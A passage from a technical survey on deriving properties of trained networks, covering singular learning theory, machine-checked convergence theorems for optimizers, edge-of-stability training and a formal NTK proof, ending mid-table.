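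Quasi-Borel spaces also allow every measurable function as a primitive, including many that no programmer would write, and this limits what anyone can prove about all programs. The ωPAP spaces allow only piecewise analytic primitives. With this restriction, Huot, Lew and colleagues prove that if a program halts with probability 1, its weight is differentiable almost everywhere as a function of the random draws. Mak and colleagues had already proved this with a longer argument. The result matters for samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which use the gradient of the weight to find runs with high weight.

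Huot, Lew and colleagues also prove that the outputs of every program that returns n real numbers lie on a countable union of smooth manifolds. The outputs have a density relative to a measure that counts isolated points and adds up the lengths of curves, the areas of surfaces, and so on. For example, consider a program that draws u uniformly from (0, 1) and returns the pair (u, u). All its outputs lie on the diagonal of the unit square, which has zero area, so no density function on the plane can describe them. Relative to length along the diagonal, however, their density is 1/√2.

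### The distribution of final weights

A training loop whose loss is piecewise analytic is a program that draws random numbers and returns weights, so the theorem about manifolds applies to it, even though neither theorem is specifically about training. The loop's denotation is the distribution of final weights over seeds.

We can work this out for the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with its one training example, the input (1, 1) with output 2. Let training draw both initial weights uniformly from (0, 1) and take one step of size ½. The whole program then simplifies to this:

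```
w₁ ← uniform(0, 1)
w₂ ← uniform(0, 1)
d ← w₁ − w₂
return (1 + d/2, 1 − d/2)
```

The step maps the unit square onto the segment of the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 between (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), so the final weights have no ordinary density in the plane. Their density relative to length along the line is √2·(1 − |d|), which is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends.

The flattening happens only because the step size is exactly ½. With a step size of 0.4, each step divides the distance to the line by five. After T steps the square is a thin parallelogram of area 0.2^T, on which the weights have the ordinary density 5^T. The loss's second-derivative matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and ½ is the only step size η for which 1/η equals one of them. The same condition appeared in the proof that gradient descent with AD gradients converges.

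The model's prediction on (1, 0) is its first weight, 1 + d/2, which exceeds 1.25 when d is greater than ½. The initial weights with d greater than ½ form a right triangle in one corner of the square, with two sides of length ½, so the probability is exactly 1/8.

This is a theorem about the learned function, and similar ones hold for every other input. The learned function is x₁ + x₂ + (d/2)(x₁ − x₂), so when x₁ ≠ x₂, the prediction differs from x₁ + x₂ by more than c·|x₁ − x₂| with probability (1 − 2c)², for any c between 0 and ½. We can also make statements about several inputs at once. For example, the predictions on (1, 0) and (0, 1) vary from run to run but always sum to 2.

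For a large network, too, the probability that the learned function has some property is the volume of the set of random draws that lead to it. In the example this set is a triangle. In a modern system the draws include an initial value for nearly every weight, as well as the order of the data, so the set may have hundreds of billions of dimensions. Its shape can also be complicated, because every ReLU can take a different branch for different draws. Training a network with just 100 ReLUs for 10 steps on one example involves 1,000 ReLU evaluations, which could divide the draws into as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces with a different formula on each. A machine-checked proof guarantees that the Certigrad system's sampled gradients are correct on average, but this guarantee doesn't establish how the final weights are distributed.

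Some programs have denotations that no algorithm can evaluate. Staton describes a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads, counts the tosses, and observes that a given computation halts after exactly that many steps. Its total weight is positive if and only if the computation ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. A training run with a fixed number of steps doesn't have this problem. On a real computer with a 64-bit seed, it has at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ outcomes, and in principle someone could list them all by training the network once with each seed.

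In practice, people estimate the probability of an outcome by training with a few seeds and counting how often it occurs. If the true probability is 1/8, an estimate from six runs has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the probability itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 1,100 runs.

### The posterior and the learning coefficient

Bayesian statistics has a different distribution over weights, which we can write down without reference to a training loop. It starts from a prior φ(w) and gives more probability to weights that predict the data well. After n examples, the posterior is

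p(w | data) = e^(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) / Zₙ.

Here Lₙ(w) is the average negative log-probability that the model with weights w gives to the correct outputs, and Zₙ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Computing Zₙ for a large network is as infeasible as computing the volumes above. But singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the posterior behaves as n grows.

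The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient λ. Let K(w) be the expected loss at w minus its minimum, and let φ(w) be the prior density. The integral ∫K(w)^z φ(w) dw, as a function of z, has its largest pole at −λ. Equivalently, the prior probability that K(w) is less than ε shrinks like ε^λ as ε tends to 0, apart from logarithmic factors. So a smaller λ means that the prior puts relatively more probability on nearly optimal weights.

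In the two-weight model with a normal prior, K(w) is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The weights with K(w) < ε form a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If the loss had a single bowl-shaped minimum, λ would be half the number of weights, which is 1 here. Models with such minima are called regular, and neural networks are not regular.

Watanabe's free-energy formula shows what λ does. For a small region around a point w* where the expected loss is lowest in that region, let Fₙ be minus the logarithm of the integral of e^(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) over the region. Then

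Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n + terms of order log log n,

and the posterior probability of the region is proportional to e^(−Fₙ). Suppose two regions fit the data equally well and have coefficients of 3 and 5. The posterior favors the first by a factor that grows roughly like n², which is a million to one at n = 1,000.

A region with a worse fit can also be favored when n is small enough. If its loss is higher by 0.01 per example but its coefficient is lower by 2, the two leading terms of the formula favor it until n reaches about 1,460, after which the region with the better fit dominates.

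### Programs as singularities

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) applies this theory to finding a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The programs are Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. For each combination of symbol and state, the table specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move along the tape. A universal Turing machine reads such a table and carries it out.

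Tables are discrete, so they have no gradient. Clift and colleagues replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries, and the universal machine draws a new sample each time it reads an entry. This gives a continuous space of noisy programs, in which ordinary programs are the points where every entry is certain. The ordinary programs that solve the problem are singularities of K, points where both K and its gradient are zero.

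One of their test problems is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The space of noisy programs has 30 dimensions, so a regular model would have λ = 15. Clift and colleagues estimated λ by sampling from the posterior and got values from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the settings. They acknowledge that these estimates are rough, but they fit with a separate argument that λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8, because the solutions include a 14-dimensional family. They also prove an upper bound on λ that is proportional to the size of the smallest program that solves the problem (its number of states times its number of symbols), so a problem with a short solution has a low learning coefficient.

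Length is only one of the features that affect λ. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) shows how λ also depends on what happens when parts of a program fail. During a run, the universal machine reads the same table entry many times, and any of these readings may go wrong. An error syndrome is a record of which readings go wrong. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of syndromes with a single error, of type i, that change the program's output on x. If wᵢ is the probability of an error of type i, then for small wᵢ the probability of a wrong output on x is approximately the sum of gᵢ(x)·wᵢ over i.

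Murfet and Troiani define H(w) as the average over inputs of the square of that probability. Near a correct program, H lies between two constant multiples of K, so it has the same learning coefficient. Its second derivatives there are

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 · average over x of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x).

Every higher derivative has a similar formula, which uses syndromes with more errors. So the shape of the loss around a program depends on which errors change the program's output and on which inputs they change it.

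In a calculation of the second derivatives for one program that detects As, with six input strings and two steps of running time, H curves upward in only 4 of the 30 directions. In 24 of the others, a single error never changes the output. The last two directions come from three types of error that affect only the string BA, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. One of the curved directions corresponds to errors in the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state after it has found an A, which is one of the most obvious ways to spoil its output.

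Error correction also lowers the bound on λ. If a program still gives the right output after any C errors, and we consider only the types of noise it can correct, λ is at most k/(2(C + 1)), where k is the number of those types, so correcting one error halves the bound. This result doesn't cover every type of noise, because no program can correct an error in its own last step.

Two programs can therefore give the same outputs on every input in the problem and still have different learning coefficients. With enough data, the posterior favors the one with the lower coefficient. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. It is the best argument for the Bayesian approach because, when many solutions agree on the training examples, the learning coefficient gives a quantitative reason to expect some of them over others. Murfet and Troiani caution that the smaller terms in the free-energy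 formula may matter a lot for programs, and they offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

### The posterior and gradient descent

People train networks by gradient descent rather than by sampling from the posterior, and the two methods can give different distributions even in the two-weight model. Suppose the prior is uniform on the unit square, like the initial weights in the example above. Then w₁ is always less than 1, so the posterior probability that the prediction on (1, 0) exceeds 1.25 is zero, however many examples there are. With initial weights drawn from the same distribution, gradient descent gives a probability of 1/8.

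With standard normal weights, the posterior gives the same distribution of predictions on (1, 0) as gradient descent does, in the limit of many examples. The two can differ with other priors because each run of gradient descent keeps its initial d, while the posterior uses the prior distribution of d conditioned on the sum being near 2. For normal weights, d is independent of the sum, so conditioning doesn't change its distribution. In the unit square, the sum can be close to 2 only if d is close to 0.

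Clift and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent and sampling are different processes, but say the same geometry may affect both. At a given n, a region that doesn't solve the problem can have a lower free energy than any solution if its learning coefficient is low enough. They call such regions siren minima and suggest that both gradient descent and samplers get stuck there, which might help explain why gradient descent often fails to find complex programs. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they don't test it on gradient descent or prove a theorem connecting gradient descent to sampling.

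Another option is to train with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of a suitable size to every weight at each step. With small steps and enough time, it samples approximately from the posterior. In the two-weight model, this noise would change d, which choosing random batches of data cannot do because no gradient in this model changes d.

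## Machine-checked theorems about optimizers

A proof assistant accepts a proof only if the theorem states every hypothesis the proof uses, whereas a textbook convergence proof can rely on an assumption that nobody wrote down. A machine-checked theorem about an optimizer therefore comes with a complete list of conditions, which we can compare with what happens when people train real networks.

### Sampled gradients that are right on average

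In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) presented Certigrad, which they describe as the first machine-learning system built with machine-checked proofs. A user describes a model as a graph whose nodes compute values or draw random numbers. The loss is the expected total of the graph's final nodes. That expectation is usually too hard to compute, so training uses the gradient from one random draw. Their main theorem, proved in Lean, is that this gradient is unbiased, meaning that its average over all draws equals the gradient of the loss.

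For example, let the loss be the average of (θ + z)² over a standard normal z. This equals θ² + 1, so its derivative is 2θ. The derivative computed from a single draw of z is 2(θ + z), which almost always differs from 2θ but averages to it.

The theorem has four hypotheses:

- The graph is well formed, with a unique name for each node and a single number at each final node.
- Certain nodes, which depend on the graph's structure, are differentiable whatever the random draws turn out to be.
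- Every integral in the statement exists.
- Taking the gradient of each integral gives the same result as integrating the gradient.

Selsam and colleagues also wrote a program that proves these conditions for particular models, and used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The model trained as well in Certigrad as in TensorFlow, but each pass through the data took 7% longer.

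Attempting the proofs also helped find and fix bugs. Suppose a programmer writes the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the correctness claim to the false equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), whose right-hand side is the correct derivative. In the real system, the proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results.

The theorem covers only the average of one sampled gradient at fixed parameters. It does not bound how much the samples vary or describe how the weights change from one step to the next. It also assumes exact real numbers, a limitation TorchLean addresses by making the number system explicit.

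### Noise and shrinking steps

In 1951 Robbins and Monro found conditions under which gradient errors cancel over a long run, provided each gradient is right on average. The step sizes aₙ must have an infinite sum, so that the weights can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise adds up to a finite variance. The choice aₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions, but a constant step size violates the second.

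Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, used Coq to prove a more general theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. It concerns a single real number that changes by the rule Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Wₙ, where Tₙ is the planned move and Wₙ is noise. Given the past, the noise must average zero, and its variances must have a finite sum. There must also be a target x* such that

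|Tₙ − x*| ≤ max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)|Xₙ − x*| − γₙ)

for nonnegative sequences with αₙ → 0, Σβₙ < ∞ and Σγₙ = ∞. So each planned move either lands within αₙ of the target or gets closer by γₙ, apart from a little slippage. The conclusion is that Xₙ converges to x* with probability 1.

Stochastic gradient descent on ½(w − 2)² satisfies the condition on the target. The planned move multiplies the distance from w to 2 by 1 − aₙ. For thresholds ρₙ that tend to zero, the move reduces the distance by at least aₙρₙ if it exceeds ρₙ, and otherwise the distance stays at or below ρₙ. So we can take αₙ = ρₙ, βₙ = 0 and γₙ = aₙρₙ. With aₙ = 1/n and ρₙ = 1/log n, the γₙ have an infinite sum, as required.

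This conclusion identifies the final weight, and with it the learned function of a one-weight model. The theorem can do this only because its condition on the target assumes a single possible endpoint. That condition rules out models with more weights than the data can determine, even if we extend the theorem from numbers to vectors. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) both have zero loss, so a gradient step leaves either pair unchanged. If the target is (1, 1) and a run starts at (2.5, −0.5), gradient steps bring it no closer. The inequality would then require γₙ to be at most βₙ times a fixed distance from some step on, which would give the γₙ a finite sum, and the condition doesn't allow that.

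### A convergence proof, step by step

When there is no unique target, the usual conclusion is that the gradient tends to zero. This holds for gradient descent with a constant step size η between 0 and 2/L if the loss f never falls below some number m and is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.

1. Smoothness limits how far f can rise above its tangent: f(v) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (L/2)‖v − w‖². After a fraction t of the way from w to v, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖v − w‖. Integrating over t gives the factor L/2.
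2. Substitute the gradient step v = w − η∇f(w). The result is the descent lemma: f(v) ≤ f(w) − c‖∇f(w)‖², where c = η(1 − Lη/2).
3. Since η < 2/L, the number c is positive, so every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero.
4. Add up the first T steps: c·(‖∇f(w₀)‖² + … + ‖∇f(w_{T−1})‖²) ≤ f(w₀) − m.
5. The right-hand side doesn't depend on T. A sum of nonnegative terms can stay bounded forever only if the terms tend to zero, so ∇f(w_t) → 0.

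In the two-weight model L = 2, so η = ½ gives c = ¼. At (0, 0) the loss is 2 and the squared length of the gradient is 8, so the lemma guarantees a drop of at least 2, and one step does bring the loss to zero. At η = 1, which is 2/L, c is zero and the weights jump between (0, 0) and (2, 2) forever. With a larger η, each jump overshoots by more than the last.

The proof doesn't use convexity, so it applies to many losses, but its conclusion is weak because a zero gradient doesn't even show that the network fits its data. The earlier two-layer network computes w₁w₂x and has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The gradient is zero at (1, 1), where the network returns its input, but also at (0, 0), where the network returns 0 for every input and gets the training example wrong.

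The weights need not converge either. The function log(1 + e^(−w)), a common loss for classification, is smooth and bounded below but has no minimum. Gradient descent on it drives w to infinity as the gradient goes to zero. When the weights do converge to a perfect fit, as in the two-weight model, the limit can depend on where they started.

### Rates for convex functions

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For a convex loss, a zero gradient implies a global minimum, and theorems can bound how fast training approaches it. Zhang and Shum (2026), in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean*, report that earlier work in Lean verified convergence rates for gradient descent, several of its variants and Nesterov's accelerated method.

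Applying such a theorem to a particular problem means proving that the problem meets its conditions. *SITA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do this. For the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, the model writes the definitions in Lean and tries to prove the conditions. If it succeeds, the rate follows from the general theorem. The paper's template for plain gradient descent requires a convex L-smooth loss and step sizes below 1/L, half the limit in the descent lemma.

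People often stop training when the loss looks low enough. A bound that holds with 95% probability at step 1,000 doesn't justify this, because the stopping time depends on the run. In *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) therefore study bounds of the form C·h(n)/√n that hold at every step n at once. They prove that a step-size schedule fixed before the run can achieve such a bound if and only if the sum of 1/h(2ʲ)² over j is finite. When h(n) = √(log n), the terms are proportional to 1/j and the sum diverges, so no such schedule achieves that rate. The rate is achievable when h(n) is any power of log n greater than 1/2.

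Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, automated the discovery of the methods themselves. For a given number of steps, their system AutoOPT solves a single numerical problem to find both the step sizes and the proof of the worst-case bound. In one case study, it did this for every number of steps from 1 to 25. A language model then found formulas that fit the numbers and wrote a proof for any number of steps, which Lean checked. The resulting method, lemniscate acceleration, improves the constant in the best earlier bound by a factor of about 1.35. A second case study gave formulas for ITEM-f, a method that researchers had known only as a list of numbers.

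The table gives the exact bounds. Here x* is a minimizer, f* is the minimum loss and ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant.

| Method | Source | Hypotheses | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal gradient with step size t | SITA | The loss ψ is a smooth convex part plus a convex part that may have kinks; exact gradients | ψ(x_k) − ψ(x*) ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2kt) |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Li, Chen and Wang | Convex and L-smooth; fresh, unbiased noise with light tails | With probability at least 1 − α, f(x_n) − f* ≤ C·h(n)/√n for every n |
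| Lemniscate acceleration | Kim and colleagues | Convex and L-smooth; exact gradients; N chosen in advance | ‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x*‖²/(N + 1)⁴ |
| ITEM-f | Kim and colleagues | As above, and f still convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖x‖² for some μ > 0 | f(x_N) − f* ≤ 4(1 − √(μ/L))^(2N)·(f(x₀) − f*) |

Each bound limits a loss or a gradient on the problem the optimizer is solving. Statistical learning theory, which *AI4SLT* (2026) formalizes in Lean, deals with errors on new data.

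Line search chooses a step size without knowing L. The optimizer tries a step of size α in a direction d and accepts it if it satisfies the Armijo condition, f(w + αd) ≤ f(w) + c₁α⟨∇f(w), d⟩, where c₁ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the step fails, the optimizer shrinks α by a constant factor and tries again. Zhang and Shum prove that the search ends whenever d points downhill and f is close to linear over short distances. They also formalize Zoutendijk's theorem, which in its standard form requires a smooth loss that is bounded below and a slightly stricter test for accepting steps. Under these assumptions, the sum of cos²θₖ‖∇f(wₖ)‖² is finite, where θₖ is the angle between the step and the negative gradient. For gradient descent this angle is zero, so the gradient again tends to zero.

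### Auditing proofs that AI systems write

Few people will read all 7,384 lines of the Lean project for lemniscate acceleration. Lean checks the proofs, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorems match the ones in the paper. In AutoOPT, a separate program called a comparator rechecks the project and confirms which statements it proves and from which axioms. For this project, it found ten public theorems that rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Kim and colleagues then compared the statements with the paper themselves. GPT-6 Astra helped translate the stochastic gradient descent theorem, and that translation went through a similar audit.

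*ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a system of the same name that works on a much larger scale. Given a published algorithm, its theorem and its proof, the system writes a complete Lean version. It has done so for 33 algorithms in 490,693 lines, with no gaps in the proofs. Several of the algorithms were designed for training neural networks, including AMSGrad, a variant of Adam.

An easy way to finish a stuck formal proof is to assume the missing fact. ProofLoom's agents must therefore justify every change to a definition or hypothesis by citing a passage in the source. A reviewing agent called Judge rejects changes that assume something the source derives. Removing Judge raised the number of wrong repairs from one to six in a test on 43 recorded obstacles.

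For fifteen of the tasks, a human reviewer and a language model also scored each formalization separately, without knowing which system had produced it, and a second human expert settled disagreements. ProofLoom averaged 6.3 out of 7 on textbook algorithms and 6.4 on research papers, compared with 4.9 and 5.0 for the best competitor. A score of 6 allows a few hidden assumptions, as long as they aren't central. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors by the reviewing models could shift a theorem away from its source.

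One line of a textbook proof about stochastic mirror descent skips a step that a formal proof must include. The method generalizes stochastic gradient descent by measuring distances in a way that suits the problem. The textbook assumes that the sampled gradient is unbiased at each fixed x, but the proof needs it to be unbiased at the current point, which is random and depends on earlier samples. To derive the second condition from the first, ProofLoom had to specify how each sample is related to the past and prove an additional lemma.

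Wang and colleagues give a counterexample for a related accelerated method that shows why it matters whether each step draws a fresh sample. Let the loss be x²/2 and the sampled gradient x + Z, where Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sampled gradient is unbiased at any fixed x, but if every step reuses the same Z, the iterates converge to −Z instead of to the minimum at 0. Ordinary training doesn't draw fresh samples either. It usually shuffles a dataset and passes through it, so by the end of a pass the earlier examples determine which ones are left.

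### Training at the edge of stability

The loss is not convex even for the network that computes w₁w₂x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. So none of the bounds in the table applies to this network. Zhu's machine-checked theorem covers a nonconvex network loss, but only at widths that nobody uses.

The descent lemma doesn't need convexity, but it needs a constant L that bounds how fast the gradient changes, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has no such constant. One could argue that the proof uses L only along the path that training takes, where we can measure whether the condition holds. For the lemma to guarantee descent, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives) must stay below 2/η along that path, where η is the learning rate.

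Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks on the full dataset with a constant step size η. The sharpness typically rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. A smaller step size makes the threshold higher, and the sharpness tended to rise to it. With small batches the pattern is less regular, and the sharpness usually levels off at a lower value.

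So step 3 of the proof fails for much of such a run, but training can still succeed. Take the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² with η = 0.1, which makes the threshold 20, and start at (3.5, 0.3), where the sharpness is about 24.7. The loss begins at 0.0025, climbs to about 3.9 over eleven steps, and is back below 0.005 five steps later. The weights settle near (2.6, 0.39), where the sharpness is about 14. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4η²r², where r = w₁w₂ − 1 is the current error. Large errors therefore make the two weights more equal, which lowers the sharpness until the run becomes stable.

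The descent lemma can't explain this recovery, because it gives no guarantee in the region where the run begins. A theorem that covered practical training would have to describe the oscillation and its effect on the weights, but all the machine-checked results above depend on assumptions that rule it out.

### Errors that the proofs expose

Defenders of this work can accept that the hypotheses are unrealistic and still point to the problems formalization has found in published sources. ProofLoom exposed 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the sources of 22 of its 33 algorithms. Later versions of the papers had already corrected three of the 28. In one case, a textbook corollary gives a bound of 57 for an example whose true value is about 68.

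Sharpness-aware minimization searches for weights whose neighbors also have low loss. Its generalization theorem assumes that adding random noise of a certain size to the weights doesn't lower the expected loss, but the proof applies this assumption to smaller noise. Wang and colleagues show that this step can fail by constructing a loss that equals 0.4 without noise and averages 0.473 with the larger noise but 0.382 with the smaller.

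Formal versions can contain such mistakes too. An earlier draft of Zhang and Shum's work required the smoothness inequality to hold for every positive L instead of for some L. Only functions with a constant gradient satisfy that, so theorems with this hypothesis covered almost no functions, although Lean could check their proofs. The draft also used a built-in norm that measures a vector by its largest entry, so it had to assume ‖x‖² = ⟨x, x⟩ as an axiom. The axiom is false for this norm, since for the vector (1, 1) the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The published version fixes both errors.

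The defenders are right that this is valuable, whether or not real training meets the hypotheses. Most of the 28 discrepancies are faults in a step or a formula, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the final theorems are all false. But some discrepancies change which program a theorem describes. MARS, an optimizer for training large models, limits the size of a gradient estimate before using it, but its published convergence proof omits that operation. The corrected theorem must assume that the estimate never reaches the limit.

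## Deriving the learned function from the training dynamics

Convergence theorems mostly leave open which of the many low-loss functions training produces. To find out, we have to work out how the weights change during training. Simon and colleagues argue that theorists will be able to do this, and they call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, after the branches of physics used to calculate how things move under forces.

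Simon and colleagues start by pointing out that engineers know the exact equations of training and can record every weight and gradient along the way. The obstacle is complexity, which physicists have well-tried ways of handling. They solve simple cases exactly, let some quantity go to infinity, and describe averages when they can't track individual motions. Simon and colleagues list successes of all these kinds. One that is already useful in practice is a rule for rescaling the learning rate as a network gets wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one.

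Cohen and colleagues measured the oscillations that make the descent lemma inapplicable, and have since modeled the average path that training follows through them. For several optimizers that use the full dataset at each step, realistic networks closely follow a gradient flow with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss. This agreement has been measured but not proven. Still, it gives theorists some justification for studying gradient flow, which most proofs about learned functions use.

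Simon and colleagues prefer predictions that are accurate on average to guarantees for the worst case, and they don't expect to describe everything about a network. Such a theory can establish much more about the learned function for some of the networks analyzed so far than for others.

### A proof for networks that barely move

Zhu's machine-checked theorem covers a network with p neurons that computes

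f(x) = (1/√p) · Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ).

Training changes the output weights aⱼ and the input weights wⱼ but not the biases bⱼ. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the m training inputs. The residual r is the vector of outputs minus labels.

Half of the neurons start as random draws, and the other half are copies of them. One member of each pair has output weight +1 and the other has −1, so their outputs cancel and the untrained network returns 0 for every input. The residual therefore starts at −y, where y is the vector of labels.

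The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is an m × m matrix K. Its entry K_ab is the inner product of the gradients of f(x_a) and f(x_b) with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a small step that raises the output at x_b also raises the output at x_a. Gradient flow moves the weights at the rate −Σ_b r_b ∇f(x_b). The output at x_a then changes at the rate −Σ_b K_ab r_b, which gives the residual equation:

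dr/dt = −K·r.

It follows that ‖r‖² falls at the rate 2rᵀKr, which is at least 2μ‖r‖² while the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ. The rest of the proof shows that this eigenvalue stays at least some fixed μ > 0, so the error shrinks exponentially.

1. The theorem assumes that the average of K over the random draw of neurons has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀, with λ₀ > 0. Otherwise there could be a pattern of errors that the average kernel does nothing to reduce.
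2. At the start, K is itself an average of p/2 independent matrices, one for each pair of neurons. The matrix Bernstein inequality is a kind of law of large numbers for matrices. If independent symmetric m × m matrices have mean zero and norm at most R, and v bounds their total variance, then their sum has norm t or more with probability at most 4m·exp(−t²/(2v + 2Rt/3)). So if p is large enough, the smallest eigenvalue starts at λ₀/2 or more, with probability at least 1 − δ.
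3. K changes as the weights move, and here the reasoning looks circular. The weights move little because the errors die away quickly, and the errors die away quickly because K hardly changes, which is true only if the weights move little. A first-exit argument breaks the circle. Suppose some neuron eventually reaches a certain distance from its start, and take the first moment when this happens. Up to then K has stayed within λ₀/4 of its initial value, so the errors have decayed exponentially. Adding up all the movement they could have caused gives less than that distance, so the neuron can't have reached it.
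4. The smallest eigenvalue therefore never falls below λ₀/4, and ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²e^(−λ₀t/2).

Informal proofs often assume that the gradient flow exists, and they deal with the circle by a quick appeal to continuity. Zhu had to write out both arguments for Lean. What remains as a hypothesis is easy to list:

| Assumed | Proved in Lean |
|---|---|
| λ₀ > 0 for the given training inputs | K starts close to its average, with probability at least 1 − δ |
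| Squared loss, fixed biases, paired initialization | The residual equation holds along the flow |
| Gradient flow in exact real arithmetic | The flow exists and is unique |
| A smooth, bounded activation whose slope is bounded and doesn't change too fast | tanh meets these conditions |
| Two lower limits on the width p | No neuron moves far, and K stays near its initial value |

The assumption about λ₀ can fail. If every neuron starts with zero weights and zero bias, K reduces to the matrix of inner products of the inputs, which is singular whenever there are more inputs than coordinates. Earlier theorems rule out a singular K when the weights are normally distributed and no two inputs are parallel, but Zhu has not proved these theorems in Lean. In numerical estimates, λ₀ is between 0.048 and 0.066 for 16 random inputs with 8 coordinates each.

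The main difficulty is how wide the network must be. Step 2 needs about 180 to 270 million neurons for 16 training inputs. Step 3 needs 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion for 16 inputs and 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32. For inputs of length 1 and labels of typical size 1, Zhu's definitions simplify to p > (672m²/λ₀²)², so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the required width by 16 even if λ₀ stays the same. At the smallest of these widths, the proof allows each neuron to move by at most about 0.00007.

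Formalization revealed some slack in step 2. With 16 inputs, a sharper measure of the variance lowers the estimated width for one form of that step by a factor of 36 to 53. This doesn't meaningfully lower the total, because step 3 requires about ten million times as many neurons as step 2.

### Predictions away from the training inputs

All this work constrains the network's output at 16 or 32 inputs. The same calculation can say more if the kernel is constant. For any input x, let k(x) be the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The output at x changes at the rate −k(x)ᵀr, and if neither k(x) nor K changes, we can add up the changes over the whole run:

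final f(x) = initial f(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r(0).

This is kernel regression, so we can compute the final prediction at every input without training the model. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is linear in its weights, so its kernel is constant. The kernel value is 2 between (1, 1) and itself, and 1 between (1, 1) and (1, 0). With initial weights (3, 0), the residual on (1, 1) is 3 − 2 = 1, so the formula predicts 3 − ½ = 2.5 on (1, 0), which matches the result of training.

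With paired initialization the initial function is zero, so the formula depends only on the kernel and the labels. In very wide networks, the kernel hardly depends on the seed either. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can also predict the expected test error of such a model, given the target function and the structure of the inputs. We can therefore derive the function such a network learns, at every input, from its training dynamics, which is why so much of the theory starts from the NTK.

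A finite network's kernel does change a little, so the formula needs an error bound. Zhu has part of one. For any input x, the trained network's output differs by at most a constant over √p from that of its linearization, the straight-line approximation of the network around its initial weights. Zhu proves this on the assumption that the errors decay. The main theorem proves such a decay, but Zhu has not yet combined the two results in Lean because they measure distance between weights differently.

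Whether the argument gives a useful bound depends on how we measure distance between weights. If we measure a change in the weights by the largest change in any one neuron, the network's second derivative can be of order √p, which makes the bound useless. With Euclidean distance, the second derivative is at most of order 1/√p.

For 16 inputs and 2.5 quadrillion neurons, the bound is roughly 0.07 on labels of typical size 1. It also takes the final weights of the real network as given. To derive kernel regression, someone would still have to prove that these weights are close to the ones the linearized model would reach.

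### Lazy and rich training

Theorists call training lazy when the weights barely move and the network behaves like its linearization. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 30, the loss falls while its neurons stay almost where they began. When they multiply it by 0.1, the neurons grow and gather along the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. Theorists call this second kind of training rich.

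A lazy network's hidden layers stay as random as they were at the start of training, so it doesn't learn features, and theories based on lazy networks often overestimate how much data real networks need. There is some evidence that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning. But Simon and colleagues think the lazy limit is the wrong one for deep learning in general, and Zhu agrees that it doesn't describe practical networks.

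The difference affects the learned function as well as the weights. Take w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, but write each weight as a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, study such models with the initial values uᵢ = √2·α and vᵢ = 0. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with output 2. Under gradient flow uᵢ² − vᵢ² never changes, and the equations have an exact solution:

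w₁ = α² sinh(2S) and w₂ = α² sinh(4S),

where S is the number that makes w₁ + 2w₂ equal to 2. The final weights depend on the initial scale α:

| α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
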